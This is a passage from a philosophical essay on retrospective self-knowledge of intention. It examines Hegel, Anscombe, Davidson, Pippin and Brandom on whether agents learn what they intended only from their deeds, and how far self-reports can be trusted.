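# Do agents know their intentions only after acting? Retrospective self-knowledge and trust in self-reports

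## What it means to know one's own intention

An intention is what an agent is set on doing or bringing about. Most people assume that agents know their intentions before they act and can state them when asked. Much of ordinary life relies on this assumption, including promises, shared plans, apologies and a defendant's testimony. But according to a view that goes back to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), agents find out what they intended only from what they did. On a more radical version, the deed and other people's reception of it help determine what the intention was. On rival views, agents know their intentions in acting on them, detect them by introspection, or work them out much as an onlooker would.

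### One event, many descriptions

A woman comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and lights up the room. Without knowing it, she also alerts a burglar. Davidson tells this story in the first person in a 1963 essay included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argues that the woman need have done only one thing, and that "flipping the switch", "turning on the light", "lighting the room" and "alerting the burglar" are four descriptions of it.

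A woman flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally, although her doing the one and her doing the other are the same event. Whether she acted intentionally therefore depends on how the action is described. Davidson explains the difference by what he called a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions that have some property and a belief that this action, under a given description, has that property. The woman wants to do something that will turn on the light, and she believes that flipping this switch will do it. She has no such reason for alerting the burglar, because she has no idea that he is there.

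Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that an agent may know an act under some of its descriptions and not under others. Her example, quoted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, is a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses the example of Oedipus, whose single blow was intentional as the striking of a man and unintentional as the striking of his father. Hegel drew a related distinction between the deed, which includes everything an agent brings about, and the action, which includes only what the agent knew and willed. Hornsby prefers to say that the agent does several things in a single action, but this change in wording makes little difference to questions about self-knowledge.

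Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. On her definition, that answer means the poisoning isn't intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the opposite verdict on a close variant, in which the man poisons the household intentionally though he neither intends nor wants to harm them. On either view, an agent can know she is doing something without aiming to do it. Anscombe also saw that the man's excuse raises the awkward question of whether someone can determine his intentions just by saying what they are.

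### Three forms of intention

Anscombe introduced intention under three headings, and the woman at the switch illustrates all of them. On the bus, she intends to do something later, which is to turn on the light when she gets home. At the door, she flips the switch with the intention of lighting the room, and this is the intention with which she acts. She also flips the switch intentionally, which is the third form. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, stresses that Anscombe did not take "intention" to have several unrelated meanings, as "bank" does. A good account of any one form should explain why it is so closely related to the others.

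Philosophers disagree about which form of intention is basic, and Davidson changed his mind about it. In 1963 he treated the intention with which someone acts as basic, and he denied that the phrase "the intention with which" names a state of the agent. He thought that saying James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother just describes James's going to church more fully. By 1978 he had come to think that the other two forms depend on plain intending. He was persuaded by cases in which someone intends something but has taken no step towards it, as when a reviewer means to write about a book but has yet to open it.

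The reviewer seems to know her intention perfectly well, although she hasn't yet done anything from which she could learn it. Anyone who claims that agents always learn their intentions from their actions has to explain away this apparent knowledge.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that intentions for the future are usually partial plans, which agents fill in as the time comes. A reviewer may know that she intends to review a book without knowing whether she means to be kind about it. She knows part of her intention in advance, and the retrospective view is more plausible for the details she has left open.

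The intention with which someone acts provides the best support for that view. The same movement can serve several ends equally well. A driver who turns left at a fork may be heading for a town or avoiding a roadblock, and for the moment the driver's word may be the only way to tell which.

### Why anyone believes a self-report

A self-report is any statement an agent makes about its own aims, reasons or inner states, such as "I put the light on so that I could read." People normally accept such statements without checking, and philosophers justify this in two quite different ways.

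Knowing one's own intention can mean having privileged access to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines privileged access as being better placed than anyone else to know about one's own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides the idea into two claims, that knowledge of one's own mind is unusually secure and that one sometimes gets it by a method nobody else can use on one's behalf. The second claim could be true without the first, because a method that only one person can use might still be a poor one.

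The other ground is first-person authority, the default standing of an agent's word about its own mind. Suppose someone says "I believe that it's raining" and hears back "No, you don't". In ordinary circumstances, the reply is more inappropriate than false. On a view that some philosophers attribute to Ludwig Wittgenstein, self-reports have special status only because of a social practice of deferring to speakers about themselves, not because speakers know their own minds better. The practice could then survive the discovery that people are mediocre judges of their own minds. Conversely, a notorious liar may have perfect access to his intentions but no longer have any authority about them.

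Anscombe thought that an inquiry into intention should begin with what a man actually does, rather than with the contents of his mind. In her view, people suppose that an agent is the sole authority on his intentions because he can form one and never act on it. Something may prevent him, or he may change his mind, yet the intention may still be complete. It then seems that the intention can be found only in his mind, where only he can look.

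### Sincere and still wrong

A speaker is sincere if she says what she believes, and accurate if what she says is true. The Stanford entry on self-knowledge illustrates the difference with the case of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him and says so, but he is mistaken, and she does trust her mother. Her report is sincere but false. If Kate, still believing her therapist, told her mother "Of course I trust you" to keep the peace, she would be lying, even though what she said would be true.

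Kate got her belief secondhand, so one could answer that she never used her privileged method. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the method can produce false beliefs. Few philosophers now claim that people are infallible about all their mental states.

Honest mistakes about one's own intention are easy to miss because a statement of intention can also turn out false in other ways. Anscombe separated two of these. Someone who says "I am going to do it" may be lying, or she may mean it and then not do it. In neither case is she mistaken about her own mind. The dispute over retrospective self-knowledge concerns a third case, in which she sincerely reports her intention but is wrong about what it is.

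Reports about reasons leave the most room for honest error. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. The woman who turns on the light may want both to read and to show the neighbours that she is home. If she acted only on the second wish, then "I put the light on so that I could read" cites a wish she really had but is wrong about why she acted. Speaks uses self-deception to make a similar objection to Anscombe, that an agent can act intentionally while having false beliefs about why she is acting. He sees no way around this objection. Checking whether a speaker is honest will not catch such errors.

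### Two retrospective theses

The idea that people understand their intentions only after acting covers two claims. The epistemic retrospective thesis is that an agent must act before it can learn what it intended. The much stronger constitutive retrospective thesis is that the act and how others respond to it help determine what the intention was.

Suppose the woman tells herself at the switch that she wants to read. Then she leaves the book shut, goes to the window and stands there listening. She realizes that she has been uneasy since the gate creaked, and that she turned on the light so that anyone outside would know the house was occupied. In one version of the story, she already intended to warn off an intruder when she turned on the light, but found this out only ten minutes later. In that version, the epistemic thesis holds, at least for this intention, and the constitutive thesis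 fails.

The case can also be filled in to fit the constitutive thesis. The unease and the wish to read were both present at the switch, but neither was yet the point of what she was doing. Standing at the window made one of them the point, perhaps with some help from a husband who said "You were frightened". She may say "I see now what I was after" in either version, so we can't tell from her words which one is true.

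The weaker thesis does not establish the stronger one, as a comparison from Speaks shows. Physicists learn about electrons from the blips that electrons cause on a measuring device, but nobody concludes that electrons depend on blips. How someone comes to know about a thing does not show what the thing depends on. Speaks directs this point at one reading of Anscombe, on which she argues from how people ordinarily identify each other's intentions to a claim about what intentions are, though he also suggests a more charitable reading. The same point applies to an agent who learns her own intention from her conduct.

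Davidson's early account shows how the epistemic thesis could be true by itself. His condition for a primary reason requires the woman to want something and to believe something about her act, but not to have any belief about what she wants. So she could have her reason when she flips the switch and learn of it only later. Hunter (2015) argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, contrary to the standard interpretation, that Davidson did require some awareness, namely a belief about the particular act in progress (that it would light the room, say). Even if Hunter is right, being aware of the act does not amount to knowing the attitude behind it.

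The constitutive thesis implies much of the epistemic thesis, which is a tighter link than the one in the other direction. If the deed helps to determine the intention, then before the deed there is no complete fact for the agent to know, and she can at most guess how it will turn out.

### Four positions, and what each makes of an agent's word

Take once more the woman's remark that she put the light on so that she could read.

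On one view, what she goes on to do, and how others interpret it, help to make it true or false that she meant to read. What she says beforehand is then a provisional claim that her conduct has to bear out, and what she says afterwards is one interpretation of the act among others, which people who saw it can correct.

Another position is that the agent knows her intention by acting on it. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge, the knowledge an agent has of what she is doing by doing it rather than by watching herself do it. On this account, the woman's word deserves special weight while she is acting and for the descriptions under which she is acting, but not for side effects such as the burglar. This position fits worst of the four with the epistemic retrospective thesis.

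A third group of philosophers holds that the agent detects her intention. On this view, an internal monitoring process takes her mental states as input and produces beliefs about them, roughly as perception produces beliefs about her surroundings. How far to trust her report then depends on how reliable the process is. Because the link between the state and the report is only causal, it can fail without her noticing.

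The remaining position is that the agent infers her intention from her behaviour, her circumstances and whatever passes through her mind, much as she would infer somebody else's. She usually has more evidence than an onlooker, since nobody else can hear her inner speech. But on this view her report of her intention is only an informed opinion, and an onlooker who has noticed the unopened book may judge her intention more accurately.

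## Hegel's claim that agents learn their intentions from their deeds

Hegel's best-known statement of the retrospective view comes in a discussion of physiognomy, the supposed science of reading character from the face. The satirist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg had imagined someone telling a man that he acts honestly enough, but that his face shows he is a rogue at heart. Lichtenberg wrote that any decent fellow would reply with a box on the ear. Hegel repeats the story in paragraph 322 of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) and takes the man's side, saying that a man's true being is his act.

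Hegel then applies this point to the agent's view of himself. When a man's performance conflicts with his inner capacity or intention, only the performance counts as his true reality, "even if he deceives himself on the point". An agent who protests that he meant something finer is looking for the real person in his thoughts rather than in his deed. Hegel thinks this is the same mistake the physiognomist makes when he looks for the real person in a man's face.

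Hegel's reason is that people can endlessly refine what they privately meant. A man who gave money to a beggar can say that he did it from pity, then that the pity was mixed with a wish to be rid of him, and so on. The completed act ends this refining, because it is a theft or a benefit or a murder, and anyone can say which. This suggests the constitutive thesis, since it implies that there was nothing definite to know until the man acted. But Hegel adds a few lines later that carrying out an act does not alter it and "merely shows what the deed is", which sounds more like discovery. The paragraph therefore supports both retrospective theses.

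### Other passages in Hegel

In paragraph 401 of *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel writes that nobody can know what he is "till he has made himself real by action". He sees that this raises a puzzle, since an agent seems to need a purpose before he can act but, on this view, can't determine his purpose until he has acted. Hegel answers that the agent should begin straight away with whatever interests him in his circumstances, without first getting clear about himself. His nature will show in what he takes up and how he goes about it.

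That is good advice for someone who wonders whether she is really a novelist, but she still knows each morning, before she starts writing, that she intends to write a chapter. Hegel is talking about a person's talents and character. To reach a conclusion about intentions, he needs the further premise that an intention expresses these traits and is therefore just as obscure to her. The premise is weak for "I intend to write a chapter" and much stronger for "I intend to write honestly about my father".

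In paragraph 417 of the same book, Hegel describes carrying something out as displaying what is one's own in a public medium, where it becomes everyone's business. Near the start of a chapter on the Greek ethical world, he calls the act "the realized self". In paragraph 469, from the same chapter, he describes an agent learning the full nature of what he did from the deed itself. His example is Oedipus, who did not recognize that the man he killed was his father.

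Oedipus is a poor example for the retrospective view because he discovers that he killed his father, but not that he had intended to. The example also comes from an account of ancient agents, whom Hegel contrasts with modern ones. Thibodeau (2014), in *Hegel, l'intention et l'action*, suggests that the features of Hegel's theory that seem paradoxical to readers are modeled on his interpretation of Greek tragedy. If so, they should fit a modern novelist less well than a tragic hero.

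In paragraphs 112 and 140 of the *Encyclopaedia Logic*, Hegel argues that a man is what he does. He is responding to the common view that what counts in a person is the essence and not the conduct. He grants that conduct expresses something inward, but holds that the inward proves itself only in outward conduct. His target is the person who claims credit for an inner worth that never appears, such as the bad poet consoled by his high ideals. Refusing such credit is sensible, but it doesn't follow that people are ignorant of their aims.

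Levine (2022), in *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention*, combines these strands into a single argument, which he attributes to Hegel. The content of an intention depends on the action that realizes it, on the consequences, and on how other people interpret both over time, so an agent can grasp that content only in retrospect. The claim about knowledge rests entirely on the claim about what determines content, and this argument gives an opponent who rejects the second claim no reason to accept the first.

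### Deed, action, purpose and intention

Hegel explains his terms most carefully in the *Philosophy of Right*, because there he needs them to say what people are responsible for. Several of the book's most quoted lines come from "additions" that an editor compiled from students' lecture notes.

A deed (*Tat*) can include an accident. In *Hegel on Purpose*, Laitinen and Sandis give the example of someone who drops a vase while trying to open a window. Dropping the vase is part of his deed because it resulted from something he willed. His action (*Handlung*) includes opening the window but not dropping the vase.

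The purpose (*Vorsatz*) is the end as the agent pictures it when he acts. Intention in Hegel's narrower sense (*Absicht*) is the general character of the act as the agent understands it. An arsonist's match touches only a small piece of wood, but he is committing arson, and a murderer who wounds a piece of flesh is attacking a life. Interpreters disagree about how purpose and intention are related. In Levine's example, the purpose is to burn down the blue house, and the intention is to commit arson. The intention includes both the purpose and the plan for achieving it. Laitinen and Sandis treat intention as narrower than purpose. In an example they take from Allen Wood, a bomber pilot knows that his attack on a military target will also kill children. Their deaths fall within his purpose because he foresees them, but his intention is only to help win the war.

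Hegel grants agents what commentators call the right of knowledge. An agent need accept responsibility only for the aspects of his deed that he knew about and that were part of his purpose. A modern court therefore couldn't convict Oedipus of parricide, though he did kill his father. The heroes of Greek tragedy did not make this distinction and accepted responsibility for the whole deed.

Hegel counters this with the right of the objectivity of action, by which an action may count as known and willed by the agent "as a thinker". Anyone who can think knows that fire spreads. Levine explains that if the red house next door burns down as well, the arsonist can't disown it by saying that he had only the blue one in mind. Hegel quotes a proverb to the same effect, that a flung stone is the devil's. The rule doesn't apply to young children or people who are severely disturbed, because nobody treats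 them as fully thinking agents.

The two rights seem to contradict each other. Laitinen and Sandis call this the hard problem for any interpretation of Hegel on responsibility, and they examine six ways of solving it. The consequences for self-knowledge depend largely on what the second right extends. If it extends only the arsonist's responsibility, he answers for the red house as a careless man answers for damage he ought to have foreseen, and his knowledge of his intention is unaffected. Levine takes it to extend the intention as well. On that reading, burning the red house was implicitly part of what the arsonist intended, and he learns from the fire that he intended more than he knew.

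The narrower reading is more plausible. It would be strange to tell a man who forgot about the wind that he intended to burn down his neighbours' homes. Hegel also says, in the same paragraph as the right of objectivity, that the general quality of the act must have "lain from the start" in the agent's will, which means that the intention did not get its content later from the fire.

Paragraph 124 contains the line that interpreters quote most often for the retrospective view: "What the subject is, is the series of his actions." Hegel directs it partly against people he calls valet psychologists, who belittle great men by attributing their achievements to a hunger for fame. Because fame followed the achievements, they conclude that the great men were after it all along. Hegel rejects this inference, and his objection should also caution anyone who wants to infer intentions from results, because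 it implies that a deed can bring an agent something he enjoys but never aimed at.

### Taylor's expressive view of action

Charles Taylor did most to revive this part of Hegel's thought among English-speaking philosophers. Thibodeau reports that Taylor contrasts two theories of what makes an event an action. On the causal theory, an action is an event caused by desires, beliefs and intentions in the agent's mind. To understand what someone did, one traces the movement back to these causes, and the agent seems well placed to say what they were.

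On the other theory, which Taylor attributes to Hegel, actions differ in kind from other events. An action is directed at an end, which shapes it from within. Taylor infers that an agent can't easily separate her end from what she does and inspect it by itself. She has to work out what her desires and beliefs are, and she can do this only after she has acted, by considering the situation in which she acted and how she and other people understand her motives.

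This is a real alternative to the view that an intention is an inner item that causes an outer movement, but the last step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a woman's aim in kneading dough exists in the way she kneads, checks the clock and heats the oven, rather than as a separate event in her head. She could still know while she does these things that she is making bread. Anscombe also places the intention in the action, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about when the agent knows it. Taylor needs a separate reason to think the knowledge comes late, and he has one only for aims that are hard to put into words.

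### Pippin's argument that an intention is a pledge

Robert Pippin gives a different reason in *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008). He thinks that someone who says "I'm going to apologize to my sister" is making a pledge, which others may now hold her to. On the usual view, she is reporting a state that she finds in herself.

His next premise is that the content and credibility of such a pledge remain in some way suspended, "even for me", until the agent begins to carry it out. Until the woman picks up the phone, she won't have decided whether her apology will cover the money or only the shouting, and she won't know how much she is willing to give up for peace.

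The next step in the argument is that what she does on the phone counts as an apology only because there is a practice of apologizing, with standards she didn't invent. If she says "I'm sorry you took it that way", her sister may reply that this wasn't an apology, and may be right. Rose, in *Hegel's theory of moral action, its place in his system*, similarly interprets Hegel as holding that an action communicates the agent's intention to someone who can "read" it. He points to Hegel's requirement that an action have an essential relation to the will of others.

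Pippin concludes that people should listen when an agent says what she meant, but that she has no privileged authority to interpret her intentions or her act.

The conclusion is modest and hard to reject. A person whose word doesn't settle the question may still be right nearly every time, and may still deserve belief by default. The argument doesn't establish the constitutive thesis, because its second premise conflates three matters. A pledge can be vague, which leaves part of its content open, or half-hearted, in which case the person making it may not know how half-hearted it is. But a pledge to return a book by Friday has that content when it is made, whatever happens on Friday. Pippin also says that the pledge is suspended until the agent *begins* to fulfil it. On that wording, she may know what she intends as soon as she starts, without waiting for the finished deed or the verdict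 of others.

### A man who has never been tested

Pippin's view is most convincing when someone's commitments have never required a sacrifice. A man who has lived all his life in a quiet democracy may sincerely believe, and tell his friends, that he would resist a tyranny. No amount of honest introspection would change his answer.

But it is unclear what he has committed himself to. Refusing to go along might mean staying out of the party, hiding a neighbour in the attic, or letting his daughter lose her place at university. He has never considered these, and perhaps no fact about his mind settles which of them his words cover. He also doesn't know how his resolve would hold up if he were afraid. Living under a tyranny would show him, and it is doubtful that anything else could.

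Suppose the regime comes, an official asks him to sign a letter denouncing a colleague, and he signs. On Pippin's reading, he now finds out together with everyone else how little the pledge was worth, and he can't claim that he is still brave inside. But he may have meant every word and then lost his nerve. Anscombe thought a statement of intention can turn out false in this way without any mistake about one's own mind. We can't tell from the signature alone which explanation is right, but his later conduct may help, so Hegel was right to speak of a series of actions. He may be sick with shame and refuse to sign the next letter, or he may explain that the colleague would have lost his job anyway.

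If the tyranny never comes, it seems reasonable to say that there was no fact about whether this man was a resister, so the constitutive thesis gives the right answer here. However, "I would resist" is closer to a forecast about his own character than to an intention he is set on carrying out. A woman who says she has decided to review a particular book next week tells us much more about her plans, and what she intends depends much less on later events.

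### Four objections to Pippin

Pippin denies that the present changes the past, though critics may object that it must if today's deed fixes what someone intended last week. In Thibodeau's account, Pippin claims only that the meaning of what someone set out to do becomes clear over time and through a social process. He does not claim that people can invent their intentions afterwards, and a man whose scheme ends in disaster may not revise his intention to escape blame. This avoids backward causation by treating the process as clarification, but what becomes clear later may have been so all along. A defender of the stronger thesis must still explain how an intention that was incomplete last week could have guided what the man did then.

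Accidents look like an easy counterexample. When a clumsy guest breaks a vase, no one supposes he learned from the pieces that he had intended to break it. Pippin agrees, and he relies on Hegel's distinction between deed and action, on which breaking the vase belongs only to the deed. This is the right answer, but it works only if the guest's purpose was already definite. The breakage is an accident because he was trying to open the window and hadn't noticed the vase, so Pippin must concede that when the guest reached for the latch, his purpose was definite enough to exclude breaking the vase. Hegel's remarks on failure have the same implication. He says that what someone achieves may differ from what he purposes, and that an arsonist's fire may fail to catch, in which case the arsonist must have had an aim that his deed did not supply.

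Cases of repression seem to favour Pippin, but they also invite an objection. Suppose a man books a trip for the weekend of his brother's wedding, sincerely believes that he mixed up the dates, and realizes months later that he stayed away out of resentment. The objection is that the resentment must have been an inner cause all along, and the man only lacked access to it. According to Thibodeau, Pippin holds that people have only a partial and provisional grasp of their desires and beliefs, and sometimes a mistaken one, so he can accept the case. He can add that the man and his friends arrive at the resentment by making sense of the trip, the lost invitation and the unanswered calls, and that no one ever finds it by looking inward.

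People may well discover a repressed motive only through its effects. But as in Speaks's comparison with electrons and blips, the motive may still exist independently of those effects. Cases of repression are evidence that agents sometimes learn their intentions late, but they don't show that the intentions were unfinished.

The most serious worry is that a community may describe an act wrongly. Suppose a woman under foreign occupation blows up a railway line. The occupiers' court calls her a terrorist, and after the liberation her town honors her as a freedom fighter. If what she did depends on shared practices, it seems to depend on who is in charge. O'Connor's related objection, in *Concrete Freedom and Other Problems*, is that Pippin's Hegel allows people to validate their reasons only within existing institutions, which leaves little room for someone who acts against them.

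Pippin's reply has to be that the community doesn't have the last word either. According to Thibodeau, Pippin holds that the meaning of an act depends on how the agent understands it, how others understand it, and the circumstances. The woman can therefore contest the verdict, and a later generation can overturn it. This reply means Pippin isn't committed to the crude view that the majority is always right, but it provides no rule for when the three sources conflict.

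The court and the town agree that she meant to stop the trains and drive out the occupier. They disagree about whether she was entitled to do it. If the prosecutor claimed instead that she did it for money from a foreign government, that would be a claim about her aim, and she would know it was false however many people believed it. Shared practices affect the standing of her act a good deal but have very little bearing on what she was trying to achieve.

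### Abandoned plans and concealed aims

These replies all deal with agents who acted. A plan that someone drops before taking any step is a harder test. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday evening to resign from her job the following Monday. She tells no one and writes nothing down. On Sunday her manager phones with news of a transfer, and she changes her mind. She intended to resign and knew it from Thursday to Sunday, although there was no deed from which she or anyone else could learn her intention.

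A follower of Pippin might look for small deeds, such as checking her notice period or sleeping badly. Real cases usually contain a few, but the example doesn't depend on them. The follower might instead say that she only toyed with the idea. Hegel's remark that the laurels of mere willing "are dry leaves that never were green" seems to support this answer. But he has just said that we must be able to achieve the great things we will, and that otherwise the willing is worthless. He still counts it as willing, and denies her only credit for courage, which she hadn't claimed.

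The best reply uses Pippin's own idea of a pledge. She made a pledge to herself and then withdrew it, and a promise that someone cancels before it falls due was still a promise. This reply explains the case very well, but anyone who gives it must grant that the pledge had a content she understood without acting on it. She can't find out now whether she would have gone through with it on Monday morning, with her manager across the desk, and she may have been overconfident about that.

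Liars are also a problem for Hegel's claim, because they do act, but their deeds suggest the wrong intention. Suppose a swindler befriends a lonely old man in order to get into his will. He brings soup, mends the gate and listens to the same stories every week. Everyone in the street takes him for a kind neighbour, and if he died before the old man, they would go on thinking so.

In paragraph 312 of *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel observes that someone may deliberately make his acts appear to be something other than what they are. This assumes that what the acts are can differ from how others take them, so how others take them can't determine what they are. The swindler's whole series of deeds, including the call to the lawyer and the question about the house, may eventually give him away, and that is how the police would catch him. But the swindler doesn't have to wait for this evidence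 to know his own aim. He chooses the soup because it will help him get the money, and he hides the lawyer's letter because it would reveal what he is after. He couldn't do either unless he already knew his aim.

The epistemic thesis therefore fails for ordinary, well-defined aims, which make up most of what people intend, and so it fails as a general claim. It is more plausible for the parts of an aim that the agent has never had to weigh against anything. The swindler knows that he came for the money, but he may not know whether he has also grown fond of the old man. If he keeps bringing soup after the will is signed and safe, his neighbours may notice his fondness before he does.

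## How a later deed could fix an earlier intention

Pippin compared an intention to a pledge whose content stays partly open until the agent starts to act on it. The comparison does not explain how something a woman does on Friday could settle what she intended on Monday. In *Agency, Intention, and the Expressive Determination of Content*, the philosopher Robert Brandom proposes a mechanism modeled on how pronouns get their reference. Levine rejects much of Brandom's theory but calls it the most systematic account of the retrospective view he has found.

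Brandom treats an intention as a commitment that guides what the agent does and sets the standard for whether she has done what she intended, not as a mental state that causes a movement and that she can inspect beforehand. People can have commitments they don't fully grasp, as when a tenant signs a lease without reading it and is bound by its terms anyway. If intentions are like that, an agent may be committed to more than she has in mind, and Brandom thinks the deed supplies the rest of what she is committed to.

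### From "in a minute" to "now"

Suppose a woman intends to raise her hand in one minute. Half a minute later she intends to raise it in thirty seconds, and then she thinks "I raise it now". She could equally think "I do this now", where "this" refers to a particular movement with a certain height and speed. Her first intention did not specify that movement. Brandom describes building in the same way. Someone who wants a doorway in the north wall must eventually intend to nail this board between these two, because nobody can carry out a general plan without doing something particular.

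In "Anna came in and she sat down", "she" takes its reference from "Anna", a dependence that philosophers of language call anaphora. It can also run in the other direction. In "Before she sat down, Anna locked the door", the listener learns who "she" is only on hearing the name. Brandom thinks intentions resemble the second sentence. The early "I will raise my hand" inherits part of its content from the later "this", and afterwards the woman can say "That is what I meant to do."

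Brandom holds that there are two ways of looking at a single process, so Friday's deed doesn't have to change anything about Monday. Looking forward, we see the woman's intention still gaining detail. Looking back, she sees the same detail as something that was implicit from the start and has now become explicit. On this view, she has an intention before she moves, but it is less definite than it will be. Levine stresses that Brandom does not hold the more radical view that intentions come into existence only afterwards.

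The example shows that a deed always has more detail than the intention behind it, which nobody disputes, but not that the detail becomes part of the intention. A customer who orders a coffee gets one particular cup, but any other cup of coffee would have met her order just as well. Likewise, a slightly higher or slower movement would have fulfilled the woman's intention equally well.

The comparison with pronouns is also imperfect, because someone who hears "I will raise my hand in a minute" already knows what would count as doing it or failing to, while someone who hears only "Before she sat down" doesn't know who "she" is.

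### The man with the champagne

Brandom also needs to show that an agent can be wrong about what she has committed herself to. He uses an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, in which a party guest says, "The man in the corner drinking champagne is an economist." The man she is looking at is drinking ginger ale. In Levine's version, a second man in the corner, unknown to her, really is drinking champagne.

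Her words pick out the second man, their semantic reference, but the man she means to talk about is the speaker's reference. She can't tell the two apart at the time, because she thinks her description fits the man in front of her. Another guest who knows what is in the glasses can report both what she said and whom she said it about.

Brandom applies this to the woman who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. A *de dicto* report describes her intention in her own terms: she intended that the light go on. A *de re* report can describe what she intended using facts she didn't know: she intended, of an act that in fact alerted a burglar, to do it. Brandom thinks that both reports describe the same intention, and that only someone who knows how things turned out can give the second.

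However, reports of the second kind can easily be true. Brandom himself points out that if the switch is broken, we can truly say, of something that would not turn on the light, that the woman intended to turn on the light by doing it. It would be odd to conclude that she was trying to flip a useless switch. The report describes her intention using a fact about the world that may not have been part of what she was trying to do.

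The timing in the party example also doesn't suit Brandom's purpose. When the guest spoke, she was already looking at a particular man, and the contents of each glass were already settled. Someone standing next to her could have corrected her then. So the example shows how a speaker can not know what she has committed herself to, but it gives no reason to think that later events complete the commitment.

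Brandom uses "purpose" for the end the agent has in view, and "intention" for a content that extends to everything in the finished deed. Levine suggests that someone who accepts this terminology can grant that agents don't misidentify their purposes, since they settle these for themselves. But most people use "intention" to mean something much closer to Brandom's "purpose". If agents know their purposes in advance, the ordinary view of self-knowledge still largely holds.

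Brandom's comparison with a military order is more persuasive. A colonel orders a captain to move his troops across a river by the end of the day. To get them across, the captain has to build a bridge, and to build it he has to cut down sixty trees. According to Levine, Brandom counts cutting down the trees as part of the order, though the colonel didn't know it would be necessary. This seems at least partly right, because the captain would have disobeyed the order if he had failed to move the troops on the grounds that nobody had mentioned trees.

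But the trees were necessary because the river was deep and had no bridge, which was already true in the morning. When the colonel gave the order, his intention committed him to felling the trees, though he hadn't considered this and learned it only later. It is also doubtful that he intended to fell them. If they had been an orchard that fed the nearest village, he might have cancelled the order once he heard what it would take.

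The case changes if there is also a ford five miles upstream. The captain can then carry out the order by marching to the ford or by felling trees for a bridge, and nothing that morning settles which he will choose. If he chooses the bridge, his decision adds a detail the order left open, but it doesn't reveal that the colonel had ordered a bridge all along.

### Swimming a river and alerting a burglar

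Levine tests Brandom's theory on four cases, one of them modelled on the colonel's order. In it, a traveller intends to cross a river by the end of the day and finds that she will have to swim. Levine accepts this as a case of retrospective determination, because anyone who intends an end takes on responsibility for the means it strictly requires. The swim was therefore implicit in her intention, and she can see this when she looks back.

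But the traveller is still on the bank when she discovers that she must swim, and she then decides whether to go on. If she is a weak swimmer, she may go home. She has discovered a requirement of her plan, which was there before she arrived because the river was in the way. Her intention to swim is new. She forms it at the water's edge and knows about it when she dives in, so she doesn't need to wait until she has swum to learn of either the requirement or the intention.

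Levine denies that alerting the burglar belongs with the traveller's swim, although Brandom treats the two alike. The traveller carries out her intention to cross when she swims. For the woman at the switch, alerting the burglar is an accidental result of her intention and carries out no part of it. She did alert him, but an onlooker who knew the whole story would naturally say that she did more than she intended. She had no intention to alert him when she acted, and none came into being later.

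Hegel's right of knowledge seems to support Levine here. But Brandom (2011), in *Some Post-Davidsonian Elements of Hegel's Theory of Agency*, thinks Hegel eventually wants to go beyond this modern view of responsibility. On Brandom's reading, Hegel hopes to recover the attitude of the tragic heroes in a future community where everyone takes responsibility for what each member does.

In the burglar case, Levine considers whether members of such a community might all accept responsibility for living in a society that has burglars. He replies that they would then be answering for the social conditions behind the alarm, but the alarm itself would still be an accident. He seems right, because even people who agreed to share the cost of one another's accidents would have to know which events were accidents.

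Brandom's wide use of "intention" also has the awkward result that an agent's intention can remain unsettled after he acts. Brandom observes that only time will tell whether an investment someone made yesterday was the wisest financial decision of his life or the most foolish. This is plainly true of the investment. But if the intention includes everything the deed contains, then what the investor intended yesterday is also unsettled, and may remain so after his death. Yet he bought the bond to save for his retirement, and he could have said so that day.

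### The bad poem

Hegel had no sympathy for the bad poet who consoles himself with his high ideals. Brandom goes further and says that a bad poem shows exactly what its creator intended, "however it might seem to its author", and is not the botched execution of a fine plan. On this view, the poet started with a general project, which became definite only as he wrote these words in this order, so he had no finished poem in his head for the written one to fall short of. Brandom acknowledges that slips, as when a painter's hand jerks, still need an explanation.

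John McDowell had objected to Pippin's similar use of the example, in a passage Levine quotes. McDowell agrees that the brilliant inner poem is a myth, but he thinks it abuses the concept of intention to say that the man's intention turned out to be to write that bad poem. The man did write it intentionally, since he deliberately put just those words in that order. But he made his intention specific in carrying it out, and "he did not find out what it was all along".

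Levine thinks Brandom can avoid this objection. On his reading, Brandom claims that the poet finds out what his intention *has turned out to be*, which is to write this exact poem. The poem happens to be bad, but on this reading the poet doesn't uncover an old intention to write badly.

That answer is less convincing because Brandom doesn't keep to it. He also writes that the final "this" picks out "what we were all along referring to", and that, from the standpoint of the result, the process reveals an intention that was present all along. McDowell denies that the intention was present all along. Brandom could reply that he is describing only how the process looks from the end, and that from the beginning it looks like one of filling in. But then "He intended this poem all along" is just a way of telling the story afterwards, and McDowell can agree that people tell it that way without accepting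 that the poet had any such intention when he sat down to write.

McDowell also gives a better account of when the poet's intention becomes detailed. Suppose the poet hesitates between "ash" and "dust" and chooses "ash". He knows which word he is choosing as he chooses it, and no later reader has any part in the choice. Much of what he intends therefore takes shape after he has started, through decisions that he makes and knows about at the time. But he never intended the poem to be bad, and he may have worked hard to prevent it.

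In Levine's version of the case, the poet wants to write a melancholy poem about loss but produces a bitter one. On McDowell's view, the poet can learn from his readers what his poem means, but not what he intended. Levine thinks the poet may also learn about himself, because the poem may express a bitterness he hadn't noticed. He adds that writing a poem is a kind of experiment, because even a good poet can't fully control how his plan, skill and feelings will combine, so the poem will also have meanings beyond his intention.

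Plausibly, people sometimes discover their feelings this way. But a person can be bitter without intending to express bitterness. A bitter man may intend to write a tender poem and fail because he is bitter. His readers can then show him why he failed, even though he was right about what he intended.

### A kind remark that mocks

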